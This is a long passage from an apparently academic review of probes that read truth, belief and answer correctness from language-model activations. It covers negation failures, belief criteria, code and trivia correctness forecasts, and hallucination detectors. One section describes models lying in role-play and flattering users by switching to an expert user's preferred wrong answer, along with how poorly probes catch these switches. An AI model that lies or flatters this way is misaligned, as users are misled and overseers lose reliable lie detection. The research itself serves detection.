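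In the same re-check, the words-only classifier and the probes did much worse on another transfer, from "x is larger than y" to "x is smaller than y". The words-only classifier got every sentence wrong, probably because it had learned that sentences starting with a big number tend to be true, which reverses when "larger" becomes "smaller". The probe on the 13B model scored 7 per cent and the one on the 70B model 55 per cent. A probe trained on one kind of comparison can therefore learn almost the same shortcut as a words-only classifier. The probes that transferred to Spanish had been trained on both kinds of comparison, where the shortcut fails.

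Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their probes detected probable text. For affirmative statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70B model gave the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. They also trained other probes on 10,000 non-factual texts that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on affirmative statements about translations but worse than chance on some datasets where probable text tends to be false. Probability alone therefore does not explain the truth probes' success.

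### Contrast-consistent search

Supervised probes need labels, which is a drawback if the eventual aim is to check claims that people cannot check themselves. Contrast-consistent search does without them. Let xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ be the activations for the "Yes" and "No" versions of question i, and let p be the probe's output, a number between 0 and 1. The fitting makes this quantity as small as possible over N questions:

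L = (1/N) Σ [1 − p(xᵢ⁺) − p(xᵢ⁻)]² + (1/N) Σ [min{p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻)}]²

The first sum is the consistency term, which is zero when the two numbers add up to one. The second is the confidence term, which is small when at least one of the numbers is close to zero. The table shows both terms for one question.

| p for "Yes" | p for "No" | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
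| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show that the fitting favours extreme values even if the model is unsure, so the outputs are not degrees of belief. Swapping "Yes" and "No" in every row would leave the totals unchanged, so the method can find a direction without showing which end of it means "true". The researcher has to use a few known facts to determine that.

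Many properties other than truth also satisfy the formula. A probe could give 1 to every "Yes" version and 0 to every "No" version, so Burns and colleagues remove this shortcut by subtracting each group's average activation before fitting. But a probe could still give "Yes" a 1 and "No" a 0 when the question mentions a river, and do the opposite when it doesn't. Its total would be zero even though it has nothing to do with truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes a general proof of this kind by Farquhar and colleagues, who also found that such methods miss the model's knowledge when truth is not the most prominent difference in the data.

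In simple datasets, truth is often the most prominent difference between statements. When Marks and Tegmark applied contrast-consistent search to pairs of statements with opposite truth values, it transferred about as well as supervised probes in the two larger models. Its success thus depends on researchers choosing data in which little besides truth varies, which is hard to do for the difficult claims that motivated the method.

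### Why negation broke the early probes

Herrmann and Levinstein tested both methods on sentences containing "not". On a dataset of common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method, even though the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. Contrast-consistent search also proved fragile. If a probe correctly classifies "Penguins can fly" as false but also classifies "Penguins cannot fly" as false, it has not found what the model believes about penguins.

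The likely cause is association. Paris and France are associated in people's minds and in text, and in affirmative sentences that association predicts the label as well as truth does.

| Sentence | True? | Are the city and country associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

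The columns agree in the first two rows and are opposite in the last two, so a probe that tracked only association would classify every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found that true and false statements separate along two directions in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. The first direction, G, separates true from false in the same way for affirmative and negated sentences. The second, P, also separates them, but its sign reverses when the sentence is negated. The difference between true and false is therefore G + P for affirmative sentences and G − P for negated ones.

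A short calculation shows what happens to a probe fitted on affirmative sentences by subtracting averages. It points along G + P. How well it separates negated sentences depends on the product of that direction with theirs:

(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

The probe ranks negated sentences correctly if G is longer than P, performs at about chance if they are equally long, and ranks them backwards if P is longer. As with the number comparisons, the remedy is to include cases in which the shortcut and the truth disagree. Fitting the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences does this, which cancels P and leaves G.

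In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tracked the two directions through all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and G for about 10 per cent. As the formula predicts, probes fitted on affirmative statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards from layer 4 to layer 10, with AUROCs near 0. By layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had examined, P and G each accounted for about a third of the variation. In the middle layers, G accounted for the larger share, and the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes one stage of the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth.

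Probes may instead fail to transfer because the model itself does not represent truth consistently. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. They infer that only capable models represent truth consistently, and that Herrmann and Levinstein were wrong to attribute the failures to the probes.

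However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so "all six" may include weak results. They also read each model at a single layer, which in Llama 3.1 8B was layer 12 or 13. Poulis and colleagues found G and P evenly matched there, and a later layer might have given a better result. The trend with capability may well be real, but testing one layer per model cannot separate it from the effect of layer choice.

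### More complex sentences and other kinds of truth

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes fitted on single facts also work on pairs of facts joined with "and" or "or". In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes beat chance on both forms for all six topics, though they did clearly worse with "or" on three of them. As a control, they fitted probes on a copy of the model with random weights. Those probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model, so the latter were detecting something the model had learned.

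Sentences whose truth has to be worked out are harder for probes to classify. Poulis and colleagues tested equations with up to three operations and counting claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Even probes fitted directly on these tasks succeeded only at later layers, whereas a probe for single facts was nearly perfect from layer 4. Transfer also got worse as the number of steps grew. This isn't necessarily evidence against a belief direction, because a small model that processes such a sentence once may not yet represent it as true or false. But validating a probe on statements about capital cities gives little assurance that it will work on claims that take several steps to check.

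Probes trained on more varied data work better on new tasks. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The probe was 82 per cent accurate on held-out questions from that set but 54 per cent accurate on eight other datasets, where asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63 per cent. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70 per cent, and about ten examples from each dataset were enough. Variety mattered much more than quantity, presumably because each new dataset breaks some accidental link between truth and another property.

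By 2026, probes were transferring much better between kinds of truth. Ying and colleagues wrote true and false statements that were definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes fitted on any one kind worked well on the other four. The fictional statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true in the novel but false as history. A direction that works for both fictional and empirical statements may track something closer to whether a statement is correct in the setting it belongs to, since it cannot be tracking literal truth about the world.

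### How preceding sentences move the score

If a probe measured only what a model believes about a sentence, an irrelevant remark before that sentence should not change the probe's score. Schouten and colleagues tested this with premise-hypothesis pairs. One dataset pairs descriptions of pictures, such as "Four children are playing in some water", with hypotheses such as "The children are wet". In another, based on school science questions, the premises are facts that support or contradict a proposed answer. They replaced some premises with unrelated ones or with random characters and measured how much the probe's score for the hypothesis changed.

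In Llama 2 7B, a logistic-regression probe fitted on science questions without premises gave hypotheses an average score of 0.50 when they stood alone. Relevant premises moved the average in the right direction, to 0.78 when they supported the hypothesis and 0.24 when they contradicted it. But unrelated premises moved individual scores about 0.9 times as far as relevant premises did, and random characters moved them just as far as relevant premises did. These ratios ignore direction, so the irrelevant text may have raised some scores and lowered others. Shifts of this size are still large errors for a monitor that must judge a single sentence. Fitting the probe on examples with premises cut the ratios to between 0.5 and 0.6.

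The word "belief" is hard to apply even when a model responds properly to context. A model given a false premise can accept it for the sake of the conversation or rely on its own assessment. Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 7B, an open model, and found that in later layers the version trained to follow instructions had a stronger tendency to treat earlier assertions as true, even against its own assessment. A probe may therefore give a high score to statements that follow from a user's false assertion. The score reflects what is true given the conversation so far, which is different from what the model would say in a new conversation.

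Not all context has such a strong effect. Bao and colleagues put five worked examples before each multiple-choice question and found that making three of the example answers false barely changed their probes' results on the question that followed. This is how the probes should behave, since wrong answers to other questions have no logical bearing on that one. However, Poulis and colleagues found that just telling the model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the direction a probe finds and can improve its transfer. Anyone who compares statement probes across studies therefore needs to know what text came before the statement in the prompt.

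### Four standards for calling a representation a belief

Transfer shows that a probe has found something general, but it isn't enough to show that the probe has found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it does on all four, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

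The beliefs researchers attribute to a model should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, because beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. If these supposed beliefs about everyday facts were mostly wrong while the model's answers about them were right, something else would be producing the answers. Ordinary datasets of true and false statements test for this accuracy, but a probe that detected whether a statement is accepted by the scientific community, or is true and easy to verify online, would also pass. This is because researchers can label only settled claims, so they have to leave out sentences such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", where acceptance and truth might differ.

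The condition "where the model ought to know" comes from the philosophy of interpretation. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about these and uses that assumption to work out what the words mean. Donald Davidson, whom Herrmann and Levinstein cite, held that interpretation cannot begin without it. The same assumption helps in evaluating a probe. When a probe classifies an obvious truth as false, the error counts against the probe because the model is unlikely to be mistaken, but on an obscure question either the probe or the model could be wrong.

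Mistaken beliefs are the hardest to validate. When a probe gives a high score to a false claim, it may have correctly read a mistaken belief or misread an accurate one, and the truth label is the same in both cases. Herrmann and Levinstein propose establishing a method on true beliefs first and then extending it to false ones. This assumes that a model represents its mistakes in the same way as its knowledge, which tests on known facts cannot confirm. They also considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable given the training data, which would allow for some mistakes, but it is hard to determine which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the internet. Researchers therefore need independent evidence, such as the model's answers to repeated neutral questions or tests on false claims they have trained into it.

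Scores are coherent if they fit together across related sentences. A belief that the cup is to the right of the dog should come with a belief that the dog is to the left of the cup, and a high score for a sentence should mean a low score for its negation. Otherwise, the question of what the model believes has no single answer. Coherence can be tested without knowing which sentences are true. For example, the scores for "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" should add up to one, although nobody knows which is true. The early probes failed this test on negation. A probe could also pass by tracking what is true in a particular fictional world, since a consistent story obeys the same logic as reality. This is a practical concern because Ying and colleagues found transfer between fictional and empirical statements.

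The property "accepted by most people" is slightly less coherent than it might seem. If 60 per cent of people accept one claim and 60 per cent accept another, as few as 20 per cent may accept both, so most people can accept each claim without most people accepting the two together. Sentences joined by "and" could therefore show that a probe tracks popular opinion rather than truth, but only if they concern matters on which people disagree. On settled facts, nearly everyone accepts both halves, so truth and popular acceptance give the same results.

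Uniformity requires that one way of decoding work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this is partly for the researcher's benefit, because a probe is most valuable on subjects without labels. Researchers can test uniformity by training a probe on one subject, such as numbers, and applying it to another, such as Spanish vocabulary. A direction whose sign flips between subjects counts as two ways of decoding, so the inversions on negated statements are evidence against uniformity. What counts as one way may change as tools improve. If a rule could predict that simple facts appear at early layers and combined ones at later layers, a probe that followed the rule would still be uniform. A probe that tracked popular acceptance would easily meet the requirement, since people have opinions on most subjects.

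The use criterion requires the model to draw on the representation, as a belief, when it decides what to write, because a representation could be accurate without affecting the output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and then asking what to take out in the rain. A model that had used the belief might now recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella. A representation of something other than belief could also pass a test like this. When Marks and Tegmark shifted activations in the 13B model along a direction fitted only on probable and improbable text, the model's verdicts on false translations moved 70 per cent of the way to its verdicts on true ones.

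The four standards rule out many probes, including those that failed on negation, but a probe that tracks popular acceptance can meet all four if the test sentences are uncontroversial. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed", and Bao and colleagues expect that such probes capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted opinion. A model trained on human writing would plausibly represent what people accept. Testing whether a probe tracks popular acceptance or the model's own view requires claims on which the two differ, and these are rare in the standard datasets.

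### Whether a next-word predictor can have beliefs

Sceptics such as Murray Shanahan, whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, hold that a system built only to predict text doesn't really know anything. On this view, a truth direction is a statistical by-product of text, and anyone who calls it a belief mistakes a model of language for a model of the world.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that tracking truth may be a good way to predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could happen in a one-layer model, trained on text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. In such text, working out whether the earlier statements are true helps to predict the next one. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Over a much longer period,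 it learned to separate true from false along a line, and its predictions improved. Ravfogel and colleagues found supporting patterns in full-sized language models.

This answers the claim that prediction alone could never produce a distinction between true and false, but a more modest scepticism is still possible. The small model did better by distinguishing between kinds of text, and in real text, tracking which kinds of source are usually right may help prediction in the same way as tracking truth. Some sceptics also think that beliefs require an intention to communicate, or contact with the things that words refer to, and probe experiments don't address either requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein set those questions aside and treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question. They say that if no representation meets their standards, talking about beliefs in language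 models would probably not be very useful.

### From sentences the model reads to sentences it writes

When a model reads a researcher's sentence, "Paris is in Japan", and a probe gives it a low score, the probe has detected a falsehood in the input, not in a claim the model made. When the model writes the same sentence, its activations may also reflect the instructions it is following, the user it is addressing and the answer it will give. Success on statements written by researchers doesn't show whether these factors affect the probe.

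Probes fitted on written statements transfer moderately well to a model's honest attempts at trivia questions. Bao and colleagues sampled twenty answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B, of which 55 per cent were right, and scored them with a probe fitted only on written statements. The probe accepted 80 per cent of the answers, and 64 per cent of those were right, which implies that only about 20 per cent of the rejected answers were right. This makes the probe a useful filter, although more than a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. Nothing in the experiment gave the model a reason to mislead, so the wrong answers were probably honest errors or chance draws from a wide range of guesses.

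The evidence is mixed for answers that the model gives under pressure. Bürger and colleagues applied their general truth direction to role-played scenarios in which the model itself produces the lies. Its accuracy on these was 82 per cent according to their conference abstract, but 95 per cent according to an online summary of *Truth is Universal*. The direction might also combine several features rather than represent one, according to the summary, in which case it could fail on new kinds of text.

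The probes of Ying and colleagues transferred well among five kinds of truth but did badly on flattery. The researchers asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and stated a preferred answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. In the chat versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes fitted on factual, logical, definitional and fictional statements detected these switches with AUROCs of only 0.62 and 0.59. In the base versions, before the training that turns a model into an assistant, both figures were 0.74. Ying and colleagues conclude that this training moves flattery away from other kinds of falsehood in the model's activations.

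Another possible explanation is that the model changed its belief along with its answer, because an expert's opinion is evidence. The dataset's belief label was recorded before the user spoke, so a score near chance could mean that the probe missed a lie or that the model was not lying.

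## Tests that predict whether a model's own answer is right

Researchers can grade a model's own answers to questions and train a probe to predict the grades. This is closer to how people use chatbots than having the model read prewritten statements, because the model produces the words itself.

### What a correctness label records

A program or a second model grades each answer against an answer key. A probe applied to the model's activations at the end of the question predicts that grade before the model answers, while a probe applied to its activations on the answer is closer to checking the answer.

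An answer's grade depends on both the model and the world. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it learned that in training. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney, the grade would change from wrong to right, although the model and its belief would stay the same. A probe measures only the model's internal state, so it can predict grades only if something in that state, such as familiarity with the subject, tends to accompany right answers.

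The grade also depends on how the researcher defines success and how long the model's answers can be. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses several definitions of success, including whether the most common of five sampled answers is right and whether any of the five is. The same question can fail the first definition and pass the second. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), 60.6 per cent of a model's answers to school mathematics problems counted as correct when it could write at most 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2 per cent of the answers the grader could read were correct. A probe trained on grades from the 224-token limit would partly learn which problems need longer answers.

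### Forecasts made before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted their correctness direction, the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, on trivia questions. They then tested it unchanged on five other question sets. For comparison, they trained a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

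| Test questions | Correctness direction | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia not used in fitting | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries that cities belong to | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

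On trivia, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, so a good score on familiar questions doesn't require access to activations. The direction did better than the classifier when the questions changed. A text classifier can learn which trivia topics tend to be hard, but that helps little with questions about birth years. The direction must have captured something that depends less on topic.

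The trivia direction worked on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone don't explain its failure on word problems. A word problem takes several steps, and the model has not yet written any of them at the end of the question. Directions fitted on word problems did reasonably well on other word problems, so the activations contain some relevant information that the trivia direction doesn't capture.

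Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt urged them to answer in a set format, and these questions had the lowest scores on the direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had graded such responses as wrong when fitting the direction, which partly explains the low scores. But the questions also scored lower than those the models tried to answer and got wrong, which the grading alone does not explain. They therefore suggest that the direction could equally be called a confidence direction. One model's answers about birth years fit this reading. The correct answers with the highest scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and a wrong answer with a high score put the birth of A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, ten years too late.

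Probes can also predict whether a model will write correct code, as judged by running the program against tests. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 444 programming tasks, of which it solved 40 per cent at the first attempt. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which tasks the model would solve with an AUROC of 0.881. Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco then removed length from the activations by predicting each of their 2,560 numbers from the prompt's length and subtracting the prediction. The probe still scored 0.842, so it relied on much more than length.

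### Difficulty as a rival explanation

Length is a weak proxy for difficulty, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Lugoloobi and colleagues used a stronger one, a linear model based on which words occur in the problem, with rare words weighted more heavily. On tasks from LiveCodeBench, the benchmark Di Cicco used, this baseline came close to the probes for two small coding models, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.84 against 0.91 and 0.90. For a third model it did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested different models from Di Cicco and defined success more leniently, so their results do not show how much of Di Cicco's 0.881 comes from the wording of the tasks. They do show that wording can predict success on such tasks far better than length does.

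Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict the difficulty of about 4,000 competition mathematics problems. They fitted one set of probes to human difficulty ratings, which were based on the results of secondary-school students, and another to each model's own success rate. The probes for human difficulty ranked the problems much more accurately, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the probes for model success. This suggests that a model's activations reflect how hard a problem is for people more clearly than how hard it is for the model.

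But the probes measure more than how difficult humans find a question. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort, the probe's forecasts predicted failure better than the human ratings did at every level. The activations therefore contain some information about what is hard for the model. Probes trained on another model's activations could test whether that information is specific to GPT-OSS-20B or would apply to any language model.

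The linear probe's forecasts got worse when the model reasoned more. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate on mathematics from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. One plausible reason is that more of the outcome then depends on steps the model has yet to take. But a non-linear probe scored 0.76 at high effort, so the model may still encode some of the information in a form that a linear probe misses.

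A probe's score can also fall because the mix of questions changes. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) applied probes to increasingly long portions of a model's reasoning and found that their scores gradually declined. Reasoning on easy problems ends early, so the longest portions come only from hard ones. Measured separately on easy and hard problems, the probes' accuracy stayed nearly constant. The overall decline therefore did not mean that the model's internal states had become less predictive of its success.

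### Reading the answer itself

Once the model has answered, a probe can use information about that particular answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models write freely on ten kinds of task and tested probes at every token. They use the term "exact answer tokens" for the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford", since changing them would make the answer wrong, while most of the other words could change without affecting the grade.

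The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote its opening words and peaked at the exact answer. The table gives AUROCs for one of the models, Mistral 7B Instruct. Winobias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. The last row uses the lowest score the model gave any token of the exact answer while generating it.

| Where the detector reads | TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
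|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token written | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Output score of the exact answer, without a probe | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Many earlier experiments probed the last token. For this model, probes there never did better than probes on the exact answer, and on TriviaQA they did worse than probes at the end of the question. A probe may therefore score low only because it reads the wrong token. The advantage of probes over output scores also varies. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, the probe scored 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the output score.

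Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other tasks. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but they had counted inverted scores as successes, and the probes generally did little better than the output scores. The exceptions were mostly probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than one universal signal.

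A detector can also appear to work across tasks by identifying which task a response comes from. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of RAGTruth, a collection of responses to supplied documents. In one of its three tasks, the model turns structured data into prose. Human annotators found unsupported claims in 86 per cent of one Llama model's responses to that task, and in about half of its responses to the other two.

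Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every response to the data task and no others. Its AUROC was 0.71, about the same as Azaria and Mitchell's probe (0.70) and not far below a leading detector (0.73 to 0.75). Within individual tasks, one version of that detector scored only 0.40, 0.58 and 0.64. Its overall score was higher than any of these because a detector can raise its score on the mixture of tasks by recognising the data task. When they moved detectors from this collection to another, performance was close to chance.

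### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question holds the question's difficulty and the type of task constant, so any score above chance must come from a difference between the answers or between the model's attempts to reach them.

This control is also possible before the final answer if the model reasons in writing, because two attempts then differ from the first few words onward. Kirin tested it on Ouro, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The questions gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. In an earlier test, Kirin's probe had read everything before the final answer line, but 56 per cent of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking an answer already in the text. In the new test, the probe read only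 the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded any attempt in which an automatic check found an answer in those tokens.

On the first set of questions, the probe predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. Kirin then tested a second set of 1,164 questions and added facts about each question, such as the number of proof steps, to the baseline. Most of the probe's lead disappeared, with the probe scoring 0.683 and the baseline 0.681. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain that could be due to chance.

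But between attempts at the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs (95 per cent interval 64 to 83), against 52 per cent for the comparison. Difficulty cannot explain this result, but the text of the first 48 tokens can, because a simple classifier of the words ranked 75 per cent correctly. In most pairs the wrong attempt settled on its answer sooner, and nearly all of the probe's success came from those pairs. Kirin suggests that the model was settling early on a wrong answer, which a reader of the text could also notice. The same test on school mathematics gave 53 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance.

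In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) applied the control to diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly filling in and revising a partly blank sequence. They compared passing and failing programs written for the same problem. In six models, the best layer gave AUROCs of roughly 0.67 to 0.82, but they chose that layer using the same data, which biases these scores upward.

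Failing programs might look messier, so Miglani and colleagues also made small edits that changed what a program does, such as replacing "<" with "<=". The probe for one model still distinguished passing from failing versions, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks. This makes surface style an unlikely explanation, though in this test the probe scored edited code rather than predicting the model's own success.

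The probes did little or no better than the model's output probabilities. In one comparison, limited to 19 problems, the probe scored 0.842 and a measure of the model's certainty about each token scored 0.838. In another, with a conventional model, the probe scored 0.677 and the probability of the whole program scored 0.703. The within-question control removes the effect of question difficulty, but a probe that passes it may still add nothing to the output probabilities.

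### Right answers that the model does not give

A probe that can rank answers to a question can also choose among them. Orgad and colleagues sampled thirty answers to each question and selected the one their probe scored highest. This helped little when the model was usually right. When the model was usually wrong but sometimes right, or gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. They conclude that a model may encode which answer is correct and still give a wrong one.

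Recognising a wrong answer is easier than knowing the right one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore say a model has perfect knowledge of a fact only if a scoring method ranks every right answer above every wrong one. They illustrate this with the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012, and never produced the accepted answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples.

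The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, making eight right-wrong pairs. The model's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly. Its probability of answering "True" when asked whether each answer was true ranked five correctly. The probe on its activations ranked all eight correctly, with "Volvo Buses" first. Random scores would do this one time in fifteen, so a single example proves little. But across the three models, about 7 per cent of questions met a strict standard for hidden knowledge: no right answer appeared in 1,000 samples, the model gave the accepted answer a probability below 1 per cent, and the probe still ranked the right answers above every wrong candidate.

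Gekhman and colleagues may have trained the probe to score typical answers higher, because its right examples were the model's first choices and its wrong ones came from more random sampling. But a bias towards typical answers would have ranked "Volvo Buses" last, so it cannot explain the hidden cases. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32.0 per cent if the accepted answer had always been among the candidates.

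Some apparently hidden knowledge is visible in the model's output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the model said "YES" every time. A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Because the model always said yes, its answer was right exactly when the conclusion was valid, so the probe could be described as measuring either the conclusion's validity or the answer's correctness.

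The model answers "YES" or "NO" depending on which has the higher score. The difference between the two scores was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887, but "YES" always scored higher. Subtracting a constant from the difference raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without using any activations. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the output scores reached an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe recovered almost no information that was missing from the output scores.

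Villuri and colleagues conclude that the output scores already contain most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge. This is a fair warning about experiments that compare a probe with the answers a model gives. It applies less well to Gekhman and colleagues, who compared rankings, because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change their ranking. The gap Gekhman and colleagues found between the probe and the output probabilities needs another explanation.

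Hidden knowledge also differs from default belief. If researchers repeatedly asked Gemma who makes the Volvo B58, it would usually answer "BMW", and they would record either a belief that BMW makes it or no settled view. The probe's ranking suggests that the model can recognise a better answer when it reads one. It does not show that the model had considered that answer and chosen to withhold it, so the answer "BMW" is not evidence that it lied.

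### Errors that look like recall

Even after controlling for difficulty, a probe may detect only that the model is recalling something, not that its answer is right. In an experiment by Cheang and colleagues, detectors often missed wrong answers based on a learned association but missed other wrong answers less often. The researchers call the first kind associated hallucinations and the second unassociated hallucinations.

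The difference follows from how models recall facts. Early layers gather information about the subject at the tokens of its name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the end of the prompt, and later layers select the requested attribute. A model goes through all these steps when it correctly says where Barack Obama studied, or wrongly says that he was born in Chicago. When it guesses the birthplace of someone it has no information about, attention carries little information from the name. The activations for such guesses resemble one another because they mostly reflect the wording of the prompt, so the guesses are easy to detect.

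Part of this contrast comes from the sorting method. Cheang and colleagues called an error "associated" if blocking attention from the subject's name changed the model's predictions more than it did, on average, for correct answers. This definition guarantees that associated errors resemble correct answers in that respect. But the detectors could use any other difference in the activations, and the best one still reached only 0.69 for Llama 3 8B, even when its training examples included associated errors. Cheang and colleagues also altered the activations at the subject's name and at the end of the prompt, which they had not done for sorting, and both changes affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways.

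Associated errors, which are hard to detect, are most common on familiar subjects. Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by visits to Wikipedia pages. For the least popular subjects, 94 per cent of the answers were unassociated errors and 1 per cent were associated errors. For the most popular, 34 per cent were unassociated errors and 14 per cent were associated errors, so associated errors made up about 29 per cent of the mistakes on these subjects.

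An overall AUROC can hide this weakness, because it is an average of the figures for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a detector scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, the best results that Cheang and colleagues obtained with separately trained detectors. If 16 per cent of the errors were associated, as in their full collection, the overall AUROC would be

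0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89

It would be about 0.86 at the 29 per cent found for popular subjects. Both results look good, but the detector would be unreliable on the errors that most resemble knowledge.

Retraining the model worked little better. Cheang and colleagues taught Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5 per cent of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33 per cent of new questions of that kind. Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern after sorting errors by how consistently the model repeated them. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those that repeatedly drew the same wrong answer.

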